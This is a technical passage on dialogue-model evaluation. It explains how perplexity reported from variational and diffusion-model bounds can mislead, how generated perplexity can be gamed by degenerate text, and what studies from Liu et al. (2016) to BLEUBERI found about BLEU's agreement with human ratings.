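The reconstruction cost is not a bound by itself. The recognition network receives the human's reply as input and can pass information about it through z, and the KL cost accounts for that information. In the earlier example of five equally likely answers about the weekend, a model could use z to number the answers from one to five. Given the number of the human's answer, it would reproduce that answer with certainty, for a reconstruction cost of zero and an apparent perplexity of 1. The KL cost would be ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Adding it brings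 the perplexity to 1.31, the lowest any model can achieve on those replies.

The difference is also large with more realistic numbers. A reconstruction loss of 40 nats over 20 tokens gives a perplexity of exp(40/20) = 7.4. Including a KL term of 12 nats raises it to exp(52/20) = 13.5.

Park, Cho and Kim (2018), in *A Hierarchical Latent Structure for Variational Conversation Modeling*, reported both costs properly. They tested five models on technical-support chats about Ubuntu. HRED is an ordinary network with no latent variable. VHRED, from *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016), adds a latent variable for each reply, and Park and colleagues' own VHCR adds another for the whole conversation. Two versions of VHRED had extra training devices to stop the model from ignoring z. Word drop hides some of the preceding words during training, and the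 bag-of-words loss requires z to predict which words the reply contains, in any order. Park and colleagues gave costs in nats per word, which convert to these perplexities:

| Model | From reconstruction cost alone | From the full bound |
|---|---|---|
| HRED | 43.2 (exact) | 43.2 (exact) |
| VHRED | 38.6 | at most 43.3 |
| VHRED with word drop | 28.9 | at most 45.8 |
| VHCR | 24.7 | at most 52.0 |
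| VHRED with bag-of-words loss | 9.2 | at most 69.2 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. Reporting only reconstruction costs would make the model with the worst bound look almost five times better than HRED.

Not every dialogue paper includes the KL term along with the reconstruction loss when it reports perplexity. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017) introduced the bag-of-words loss and tested it on telephone conversations. Zhao and colleagues report a perplexity of 35.4 for an ordinary model and 20.2 for their basic latent-variable model, and list the latter's KL term of 11.36 separately. In an experiment on newspaper text, they call the same kind of figure "reconstruction perplexity", so the 20.2 most likely leaves out the KL term. If so, the latent-variable model's advantage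 depends on the length of the replies. Adding 11.36 nats per reply cancels the advantage when replies average about 20 tokens. At an average of 10 tokens, the perplexity bound would be 63, far worse than 35.4. They did use the full bound to choose their final models, so the problem is in the published comparison, not the training.

Even the full bound has a limitation. Park and colleagues describe HRED as having the lowest negative log-likelihood, but their results don't establish this. HRED's 43.2 is exact, while VHCR's 52.0 is only an upper limit, and VHCR's true perplexity could be below 43.2. The difference between the bound and the true cost, often called the slack, is another KL divergence. It measures how far the recognition network's distribution is from the true distribution of z given the reply. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, set out what can be concluded:

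- If a model's bound is below another model's exact cost, the first model does predict the text better.
- If its bound is above the other model's exact cost, nothing follows, because slack could explain the difference.
- If both numbers are bounds, neither order proves anything, because the two models may have different amounts of slack.

A gap of 0.1 nats per token in cross-entropy raises perplexity by about 10.5%, and a gap of 0.5 nats raises it by about 65%.

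More computation can reduce the slack in the bound. The evaluator draws N values of z from the recognition network and weights each by p(x|z,c) p(z|c) / q(z|x,c). The weights average to the true probability of the reply, so the negative logarithm of their mean estimates the reply's negative log-probability. With N = 1, the expected estimate is the ordinary bound. As N grows, the expected estimate never gets worse, and under suitable conditions it approaches the true value. If the estimate falls by 0.2 nats per token between N = 1 and N = 1,000, the original bound had at least that much slack. Jiang and colleagues warn that this works only if the weights are exact. When the weights can only be estimated, as in some diffusion models, noise alone can make the bound appear to tighten.

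### Diffusion language models

The same problem has returned with diffusion language models. These models start from masked or noisy text and repair it over several steps, often changing many tokens at once. The same reply can therefore be reached by many routes, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) explains that the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text and the number of steps. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes is impractical, so papers on these models usually report a perplexity calculated from a bound.

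The slack varies from one kind of diffusion model to another, and for that reason Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, consider comparisons of these models' bounds unreliable. The slack can also vary for a single model. Jiang and colleagues note that changing the amount of noise used in the evaluation can lower a model's reported perplexity without any further training. They also construct two pairs of models that have the same bounds but opposite rankings by true perplexity. This proves that bounds can rank models wrongly, but they add that it is not evidence against any particular published result.

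A dialogue paper that compares a diffusion model with an ordinary one should therefore label the diffusion model's perplexity as an upper bound. If that bound is lower than the ordinary model's perplexity, the diffusion model predicts human replies better. If it is higher, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Perplexity of the model's own output

Because exact likelihoods cannot be computed, much diffusion research uses generated perplexity, which one emotional-support paper mentioned earlier reported as PPL. Franca and Tong describe it as a reversal of roles, in which the model under test generates the text and a separate language model, the scorer, assigns the probabilities.

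Generated perplexity measures how probable a model's output is under a separate scorer. Its logarithm, before averaging over tokens, is the entropy of the model's output plus the KL divergence from that output to the scorer. In ordinary perplexity, the entropy term is that of the human replies and is the same for every model. Here it depends on the model being tested, so a model can improve its score by producing less varied text. A model that always writes the text with the highest probability under the scorer gets the best possible score.

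Bad text can easily get a good (low) perplexity. Franca and Tong wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, producing strings such as ", the. to of and a in that". Its output had a generated perplexity of 19.6 under GPT-2 Large, the model usually used for scoring, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for text from Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues started with 512 real passages that scored 15.14. Replacing them with 512 copies of a single well-chosen passage improved the score to 6.43, and replacing the second half of each passage with a repeat of its first half improved it to 4.63.

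Many papers also report the entropy of the words within each text to check for repetition. This catches a model that repeats one word, but not one that produces the same varied passage every time. Jiang and colleagues' 512 copies had a higher entropy than the real passages, 5.735 nats compared with 5.443. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves more generally that a generator that produces only two fluent documents with varied vocabulary can achieve the lowest generated perplexity possible at a required entropy.

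Decoding settings can change perplexity rankings even when nobody is trying to manipulate the scores. Pynadath and colleagues show that the ranking of three diffusion models changes as their temperatures vary between 0.875 and 1.0, although the text has no obvious fault at any of those settings. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested ways of steering language models towards or away from a topic. They found that repetition and sentence length distorted the outside model's perplexity. The share of distinct words in each text takes much less computation and agreed better with an LLM judge's fluency ratings.

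A dialogue model that answers "I don't know" to everything would probably have a very low generated perplexity, because a scorer trained on human text gives stock phrases a high probability, but its perplexity on reference replies would be very high. Similarly, an added training term that narrows the range of replies tends to lower generated perplexity and raise ordinary perplexity, so two papers could report opposite changes in "PPL" for the same change in training.

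### What each added term aims for

Even if every perplexity were exact and on the same scale, an added term could still change what the model is trained to produce. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) explains that maximum-likelihood training aims for the human distribution p itself. It therefore also aims for the lowest possible perplexity. Each of the common added terms leads to a different ideal model.

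Label smoothing replaces the human distribution with a mixture. If ε is the share of probability that it spreads over a vocabulary of V tokens, the ideal model is

q(token) = (1 − ε) p(token) + ε/V

Suppose people use each of two tokens half the time, so the lowest possible perplexity is 2.0. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and label smoothing of ε = 0.1, the ideal model gives each of the two a probability of about 0.45, and its perplexity is about 2.2. This model always gives a token at least 1 − ε times the probability with which people use it, so smoothing with ε = 0.1 can raise the ideal perplexity by at most a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%.

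Unlikelihood training has no such fixed limit. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add a penalty for each unwanted token to the usual loss:

loss = −ln q(human's token) − α × Σ ln(1 − q(unwanted token))

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty, and the sum runs over the unwanted tokens. With only two possible tokens, where people choose the unwanted one with probability p and the penalty applies in a share f of cases, the ideal probability of the unwanted token is

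q = p / (1 + αf)

When both tokens are equally likely and the penalty always applies with α = 1, the model's probability for the unwanted token falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and perplexity rises from 2.0 to 2.3. Welleck and colleagues' basic version penalizes words that have already occurred, except when the human used that word next. With this exemption, the penalty in the example applies only half the time, so the probability falls to 1/3 and perplexity rises to 2.12.

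The choice of unwanted tokens therefore affects how far the ideal model moves from human behavior. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to dialogue and applied penalties to replies that the model itself had generated. One penalty targets words that the model uses more often than people do, in proportion to the excess. If the excess were measured on replies sampled from the model, it would vanish once the model matched people, and the human distribution could remain the ideal. But greedy decoding overuses common words even when the model's probabilities match people's exactly, so a penalty measured on greedy replies would still move the model away from the human distribution.

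The same point weakens one of Welleck and colleagues' arguments that likelihood training gives repeated words too much probability. They found that an ordinary model's most probable next word had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words in human text. But a model with perfect probabilities could show the same gap. If people repeat an earlier word 40% of the time and otherwise choose among hundreds of new ones, the repeated word can be the most probable choice every time. Only experiments can show whether a penalty on repetition moves a real model towards human text or away from it.

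Reinforcement learning from a reward usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. The training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the new model to the reference model. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, the ideal model is

q(y) ∝ q_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all replies. The quantity being maximized then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence from q to the distribution given by the right-hand side divided by Z. Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals that distribution. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model, has an ideal solution of the same form.

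Suppose people give one of two replies equally often, the reference model has learned this perfectly, and the reward for one reply is 1 higher than for the other. With β = 0.5, the trained model favors the higher-reward reply by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. It gives the two replies probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and its perplexity, counting each reply as a single token, rises from 2.0 to 3.1. With β = 0.1, its perplexity would be 148. The reference model and the reward are the same in both cases, so the almost fiftyfold increase comes only from changing β, which controls how strongly the model acts on the reward.

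Latent-variable training may or may not change which model is ideal. It minimizes a bound equal to the true loss plus some slack. If the recognition network can match the true distribution of z, the slack can reach zero and the ideal model is still the human distribution. If it can't, training may favor a model that predicts human replies less well but has less slack. *Improving Variational Encoder-Decoders in Dialogue Generation* (2018) warns that when the slack is large, even perfect optimization may fail to recover the distribution of the data. Adding a bag-of-words loss also affects which model training favors, because it forces information into z whether or not that improves the bound.

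### When an added term raises perplexity

These examples follow from a general rule. Let C be a model's expected negative log-likelihood on human replies, which, divided by length, is the logarithm of its perplexity. Maximum-likelihood training minimizes C, while training with an added term R and a weight λ minimizes C + λR. With unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect optimization, the first model matches the human distribution and reaches the lowest possible C. If a different distribution minimizes C + λR, the second model's C must be higher.

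Suppose training minimizes C + λR, where C is the cross-entropy that determines perplexity, R is the added term and λ is its weight. Increasing λ never raises R, so it can't lower C. If it did, the resulting model would have had a lower total loss at the old weight too, and training would already have found it. Among otherwise identical models, perplexity therefore depends partly on how heavily the researchers weighted the added term.

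Real training data is limited, and that can reverse the result. Suppose people choose equally between two replies, but the training data has only three examples. A quarter of the time, all three will be the same reply. Maximum-likelihood training then gives the other reply a probability of zero, and perplexity on new conversations is infinite. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 over the two replies gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, for a perplexity of 4.6, compared with the ideal of 2.0.

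Dialogue data is short of examples in this way. Park and colleagues point out that even the Ubuntu collection, with about a million conversations, has only one or a few replies for each context, so a large network can memorize them. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls its parameters towards zero, make memorizing harder and often lower perplexity on new conversations. Neither is meant to favor one kind of reply over another. Researchers commonly decide how strongly to apply them by testing perplexity on held-out data, so perplexity is a fair way to compare models that use them.

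Unlike limited data, limited capacity alone doesn't allow an added training term to lower perplexity. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, maximum-likelihood training would find the lowest perplexity a small network can reach, even if the network couldn't match the human distribution. An added term could at best equal that perplexity. In practice, optimization is also imperfect, and an added term can sometimes help a network reach a better solution than it would have otherwise.

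If perplexity on new human replies falls after a term is added, the term has helped the model predict what people say. A rise is ambiguous, because the term may have damaged the model or done exactly what the researchers wanted.

### What an exact perplexity still compares

Perplexity is well defined whatever the training objective. If two models assign exact probabilities to the same human replies, and the evaluator leaves out every penalty and normalizes for the tokenizer, the model with the lower perplexity predicts those replies better. Sometimes that is the comparison that matters. Kang and colleagues wanted models that could stand in for human users in simulated conversations, where the whole task is predicting what people would write. Instruction-tuned models, which had further training to make them useful assistants, predicted human turns much less well than their own output. The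 base models they came from predicted both about equally well, which is a good reason to prefer base models for simulating users.

It is a poor reason to prefer them as chatbots. In the reward example, suppose one reply is kind and the other is rude. A reward that favors kindness makes the kind reply seven times as likely as the rude one, and perplexity rises from 2.0 to 3.1. Perplexity rises to the same 3.1 if the reward favors rudeness and makes the rude reply seven times as likely.

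## Studies comparing BLEU with human ratings of replies

BLEU's definition shows that it can score a bland reply above a good one, but not how often this happens with real chatbots. The best-known study of how well BLEU agrees with human ratings is Liu et al. (2016), which used replies from Twitter and Ubuntu technical support.

Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from each dataset and gathered five possible replies to each. One reply was a random line from elsewhere in the test data, and a person wrote a new one. Two came from retrieval models, one a simple model that matches texts by their distinctive shared words and the other the Dual Encoder, a neural network trained to tell true replies from random ones. The fifth came from HRED, a neural network that generates its own wording. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale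 from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two who agreed too little with the others. The median Cohen's kappa between raters was about 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the Spearman correlation between the halves was about 0.95, so the ratings were consistent enough for a good automatic metric to match them closely.

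BLEU did not come near that figure:

| Score | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical words that the models rarely produced, or that acceptable replies vary even more there than on Twitter.

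Each sample had only 100 replies. With sampling error alone, the true correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.52 on Twitter, and from about −0.16 to 0.23 on Ubuntu. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 100 replies belong to only 20 conversations.

### Why BLEU-4 seemed to work

The BLEU-4 row is odd, because only four replies had a BLEU-4 above 0.000000001. The others shared no run of four words with the reference reply, and avoided a score of exactly zero only because smoothing replaced the zeros with a tiny constant, ε. If a reply has no matching runs of three or four words, its score becomes

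BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × ε × ε)^(1/4) = BP × √ε × (p₁ × p₂)^(1/4)

Since √ε is the same for every such reply, only the brevity penalty and the matches of single words and word pairs can affect their order. BLEU-4 therefore ranks these replies almost exactly as BLEU-2 does, which explains the similar Spearman correlations. Pearson correlation also depends on the size of the scores, and it probably drops from 0.39 to 0.14 because a few replies with real four-word matches score far higher than the rest. Liu and colleagues describe BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 as noisy copies of BLEU-2 and recommend BLEU-2 for dialogue, but they add that a larger test set would contain more long matches and might improve BLEU-3 and BLEU-4.

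On Twitter, removing punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") reduced BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.20. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from punctuation and words that carry little meaning. Length also affected BLEU-2, which averaged 0.074 for replies within about six words of the reference reply's length and 0.042 for the rest, although human ratings of the two groups were nearly the same, at 2.66 and 2.57. BLEU lowers the scores of short replies through its brevity penalty and those of long replies through lower precision.

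Even the Twitter result was largely an artifact. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that every line began with a speaker marker left over from preparing the text for HRED. BLEU had counted these markers as words, so a reply with the right marker and the same first word as the reference reply already had a matching pair of words. Without the markers, the often-quoted Spearman correlations fell from 0.36 to 0.07 for BLEU-2 and from 0.34 to 0.14 for BLEU-4, and neither of the lower values was significant.

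Lowe and colleagues also collected a much larger set of ratings, covering 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter conversations. The replies came from people, HRED and the same two kinds of retrieval model. The Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.039 for BLEU-2 and 0.051 for BLEU-4. With so many replies, both figures are statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.039 accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the ranks. Raters tended to prefer shorter replies, and reply length alone correlated more strongly with the ratings than BLEU did, at 0.27 in magnitude on the test portion of the data.

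Each reply in this dataset has only one rating, and noise in the ratings lowers any correlation. This effect is too small to explain BLEU's low correlation. If the raters' agreement of 0.63 is taken as the reliability of one rating, the usual correction raises the correlation only from 0.039 to about 0.05. BLEU typically erred by giving good replies low scores. People gave 237 of the test replies a 4 or a 5, and BLEU-2 and ROUGE, a similar overlap score, both put 147 of those near the bottom of the scale.

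### Single replies and averages

BLEU's designers never meant it for single sentences. Mostafazadeh, Brockett and colleagues (2017), who used BLEU in *Image-Grounded Conversations*, accept that it fails on single replies but argue that its correlation with human ratings rises over a whole test set. This is a serious objection to relying on the study by Liu and colleagues, which correlated scores only across single replies.

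A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1% of the variation in BLEU, and 1% of the variation in human ratings, depends on which model wrote the reply. Suppose also that BLEU and people agree perfectly about the models, and that everything else is unrelated noise. Across single replies, the correlation is only 0.01. Averaging over 100 replies per model divides the noise by 100, and the correlation becomes

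0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/100) = 0.50

With 1,000 replies per model it is 0.91.

But the calculation assumed that BLEU and human ratings put the models in the same order. If the two orders are unrelated, the correlation stays near zero however many replies are averaged, and if they are opposite, it approaches −1. When the models have different training objectives, the definition of BLEU does not guarantee a positive relationship between their typical BLEU scores and their typical quality.

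A year before the study by Liu and colleagues, *deltaBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) compared pairs of systems on Twitter conversations. Each data point was the difference between two systems averaged over 100 replies. The seven systems were five versions of a translation-style system, one that also used a neural network, and a random baseline. Five crowdworkers rated each reply. With one reference reply, BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the ratings. This is clearly better than the figures for single replies but still weak for averages of 100, perhaps partly because five of the systems were so similar that they would be hard to separate with any score.

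### Adding reference replies

BLEU might also do better with more reference replies, but a natural conversation contains only one reply to each message. Galley and colleagues therefore searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar messages with similar replies, and added up to 15 of those replies as references for each test message. Not all of them fitted the new conversation, so crowdworkers rated each one and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. For example, "The weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7 as a reply to someone who could imagine how beautiful the snow was.

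Their new score, deltaBLEU, uses these ratings as weights. A matching n-gram counts for as much as the best-rated reference reply that contains it, and if only bad replies contain it, the match counts against the system. These are the Spearman correlations over units of 100 replies:

| Reference replies used | BLEU-2 | deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Only those rated 0.6 or higher | 0.34 | 0.41 |
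| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Ordinary BLEU correlates slightly better with human ratings when good references are added, but it loses some of that gain when poor ones are added too, because it treats all references as equally good. The benefit of extra references is uncertain here, since the 95% confidence intervals for BLEU with one reference (0.18 to 0.34) and with all of them (0.24 to 0.39) overlap. DeltaBLEU improves even with bad references, but people must first rate every reference reply.

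Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, had people write the extra replies instead. Their test data came from DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations about everyday life. For each of 6,740 points in these conversations, a crowdworker wrote four different replies. Other workers judged 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the original replies.

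The researchers then took 100 conversations and collected a reply from each of four models and one from a person. Five workers rated each reply for appropriateness. When there were several reference replies, BLEU used the one that gave the highest score. The Spearman correlations across the 500 replies were:

| Score | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.024 | 0.157 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |
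| BLEU-3 | 0.061 | 0.252 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.035 | 0.220 |

The correlations with human ratings were all statistically significant with five references, but none were with one. BLEU-2's Pearson correlation rose from 0.18 with one reference to 0.29 with five. Correlations improved steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at about eight.

In one of their examples, a customer asks for the check, and a model replies that it will grab it and be right back. All the raters gave this reply the top mark, but its BLEU-2 score was 0.03 because the recorded reply was a question about how everything was. With the new set of references, which included "i 'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33.

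Extra references help, but a correlation of about 0.2 still leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained. Gupta and colleagues also point out that more references raise the scores of dull replies as well as better ones, because a stock phrase has more chances to match a reference.

### Human replies that score below a model's

If BLEU measured quality, human replies should score at least as high as those of the weak chatbots of the 2010s. Gupta and colleagues tested this on their whole test set, using one of the crowdworkers' replies to represent human performance. Their models included an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, HRED, the Dual Encoder, and a version of the latent-variable model that Zhao and colleagues trained with a bag-of-words loss.

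| Source of replies | BLEU-2, one reference | BLEU-2, several references |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Encoder (retrieval) | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0.052 | 0.098 |
| HRED | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| Latent-variable model | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| People | 0.051 | 0.164 |

With one reference, people come fourth out of five. With several, they are far ahead.

The table also compares training objectives. HRED was trained by maximum likelihood alone, while the latent-variable model had much the same structure but a different loss. The latent-variable model has the higher BLEU-2 with one reference, but HRED is ahead by a tiny margin with several. On BLEU-4, HRED is slightly ahead in both cases. So the choice between two reasonable versions of BLEU, or sets of references, determines which training method scores higher.

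Human replies do not always get the highest automatic scores, even when there are several references. The test data for the Dialog System Technology Challenge 7 (DSTC7), a competition, contained Reddit threads with six human replies each. *DialoGPT* (2019) describes a chatbot that Microsoft trained on Reddit conversations and tested on this data. To score human performance, the researchers set aside one of the six replies and compared it with the others. DialoGPT's automatic scores were higher than the human ones. Its developers say this does not make its replies more realistic than a person's, because training for the most likely reply leads the model towards the middle of the range of possible replies, where it can be closer to the references than another person's reply is. This is an example, in a working system, of the consensus effect that follows from BLEU's definition.

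The two results may differ because the human replies came from different sources. Reddit users write independently and have different opinions and interests. Gupta and colleagues had one worker write all four new replies to a conversation, so the human reply they scored was compared partly with others by the same person. Shared habits of phrasing could have raised its score, although the workers had instructions to write diverse replies.

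Researchers also disagree about how to use the BLEU scores of human replies. *Coherence boosting* (2021), which tests a decoding method with DialoGPT, reports that human replies on DSTC7 score 12.36 and 3.13 out of 100 on two BLEU measures, and marks the system closest to these scores as best. Most papers would mark the highest score instead, so they would rank a system that scores 16 on the first measure above one that scores 13, while this paper would rank it below. The decoding method favors words that depend on the earlier conversation. At strong settings it produced what the paper calls creative and relevant replies, but BLEU fell because simple replies that are common in the reference data had become unlikely.

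### How well BLEU ranks whole models

Lowe and colleagues calculated system-level correlations for their four sources of replies. People rated the two retrieval models lowest, HRED higher and human replies highest. The Pearson correlation with these average ratings was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. Lowe and colleagues conclude that overlap scores are "completely deficient for dialogue evaluation", and propose replacing them with ADEM, a network trained to predict human ratings. But four systems are too few to support so strong a conclusion. A Pearson correlation across four systems must reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant, so a strongly positive true correlation could easily have produced these results. Gupta and colleagues had five systems, including people. BLEU-2 had almost no correlation with the average ratings when calculated with one reference, and a clear positive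 correlation when calculated with several. With several references, however, people scored far above the models, which can inflate the correlation, as in the original BLEU study.

The widest comparison is by Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*. They tested 23 automatic scores on ten sets of rated replies, six of which had reference replies and could therefore be used for BLEU. These are the Spearman correlations for BLEU-4:

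| Data | Number of systems | Reply-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 5 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| PersonaChat | 4 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.80 (not significant) |
| ConvAI2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| DailyDialog | 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 2 | 0.00 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| DSTC6 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.05 (not significant) |

The high correlations in the system-level column are weaker evidence for BLEU than they appear, because they come from so few systems. With two systems, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so a score unrelated to quality would have an even chance of matching each of the two perfect results. With four systems, four of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so such a score would do as well as BLEU did on PersonaChat one time in six. The 0.90 on TopicalChat is better evidence, since only one in 24 random orders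 of five systems does that well.

DSTC6, an earlier competition that used Twitter conversations, has by far the most systems and 40,000 rated replies. BLEU-4 had no useful relation to the human ranking of its 11 systems. The best of the other scores reached a correlation of 0.67, so the systems differed enough to be ranked. The BLEU-4 result also goes against the argument for averaging. Its reply-level correlation on this data was 0.30, one of its best, so its scores tended to be higher for better replies. Averaging them for each system should have strengthened the correlation, but the correlation disappeared. Yeh and colleagues found a similar gap between reply-level and system-level results for the neural score BERTScore, and suggest that overlap scores may have trouble evaluating entire systems.

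The ConvAI2 data comes closest to a comparison of training objectives, since two of its four systems generate replies and the other two are retrieval models trained to rank them. The system-level correlation between BLEU-4 and human ratings is zero on this data and 0.90 on TopicalChat, where all the systems were Transformers. But BLEU does not always work among similar models. It also failed on the DSTC6 systems, which were all based on the same kind of sequence-to-sequence network.

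Yeh and colleagues propose a different explanation: how well BLEU tracks human ratings depends on how good the models are. A poor model often produces irrelevant words that match nothing in the reference reply, and BLEU reliably gives these replies low scores. A better model's replies are mostly sensible, and choosing among them requires understanding the conversation. This explanation fits the reply-level results fairly well. Correlations are higher on TopicalChat and DSTC6, where the models were simple, than on the three datasets with stronger models, although PersonaChat is an exception. If this explanation is right, BLEU becomes less informative as chatbots improve. The systems in all these studies were far weaker than those of 2026.

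Differences in training data can also distort BLEU. Mostafazadeh and colleagues trained models to ask a question about a photograph someone had shared, and scored them against six human questions. One model learned from 250,000 Twitter conversations and used both the photograph and the accompanying text. Another used only the photograph and learned from 7,500 questions written by crowdworkers. The second model's BLEU was 8.61 out of 100, almost double the Twitter model's 4.41, but human judges rated the two about equally, at 2.24 and 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 3. Crowdworkers had also written the reference questions, about similar photographs, so the second model had probably learned their style. Mostafazadeh and colleagues offer two explanations, the similar photographs and the higher quality of the crowdworkers' questions.

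### What the raters judged

Nearly all these studies asked people how appropriate a reply was. Liu and colleagues did not ask about fluency because humans had written four of the five replies to each message, including those the retrieval models picked. They did not ask about informativeness because it seemed unimportant on Twitter and closely tied to appropriateness on Ubuntu.

In early surveys, Lowe and colleagues asked raters how informative a reply was and whether it stayed on topic, as well as how good it was overall. Raters agreed less about informativeness (a kappa of 0.31) than about overall quality (0.63). Whether a reply stayed on topic was easier to agree on, but those ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with the overall ones and added little, so Lowe and colleagues kept only the overall question. They also warn that people often give high marks to generic replies, which are appropriate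 in many conversations.

This limits what we can conclude from the correlations about added training terms. Suppose a term makes a chatbot say "I don't know" less often and attempt more specific answers. Some of those answers will be inappropriate, and the average appropriateness rating may fall even if people would much rather talk to the new version. A score that agreed perfectly with these ratings would then wrongly rank the old version higher. Repetition penalties raise a similar problem, because a rater who sees only one reply can't notice that the chatbot said the same thing three turns earlier. Yeh and colleagues examined ratings of more specific qualities and of whole conversations, but that data had no reference replies, so they could not test BLEU on it.

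### Tasks with better references or fewer good answers

Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to match human ratings better in narrower tasks, but called for experiments to confirm this. Some booking systems, for example, first decide what to say, such as that a restaurant is cheap, and then put it into words. There are few good ways to word such a message, so the task resembles translation. The evidence since then is mixed. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021), a study of evaluation on a popular collection of conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants, cites earlier work that found limited correlation between such scores and human judgments in task-oriented dialogue too.

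The strongest recent evidence in BLEU's favor comes from requests to AI assistants. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous chatbots and choose the better answer. The researchers had several large language models write reference answers to 889 requests, and predicted that the user would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU. Random guessing would be right half the time.

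| Method of predicting the preferred answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model | 60.9% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

BLEU with good references almost matches the reward models, which are neural networks trained on large numbers of human preferences. At this sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between BLEU and the smaller reward model may be due to chance.

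BLEU's agreement with human ratings depended mostly on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, gave more than 72% agreement. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared. Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to its ability to pick up facts and formatting. For example, when a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English, the better answer and the reference both contained the figure of 6.1 billion and the names of the two languages.

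This result is a counterexample to the claim that BLEU is useless for open-ended text, but it does not easily extend to casual conversation. Answers to such requests are long and often share names, numbers and structure, whereas a question like "What are you doing this weekend?" has no correct answer for a reference to contain. The references also differ. In most dialogue papers, the reference is whatever one person happened to say, which may be careless or dull. Here, strong models wrote answers meant to be as helpful as possible, so BLEU measured similarity to a good assistant. The 74% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold when a dialogue paper scores replies against a single recorded one.

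Chang and colleagues went on to use BLEU as a reward in reinforcement learning. They took 5,000 requests from a pool of 50,000, trained three models on them in different ways, and had an LLM judge score the results on four tests of instruction-following. The Llama model had already gone through maximum-likelihood training on the whole pool, to give it a basic ability to handle chat requests. The averages were:

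| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved all three models, though maximum likelihood training on the same references worked slightly better for Llama. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains depended on BLEU.

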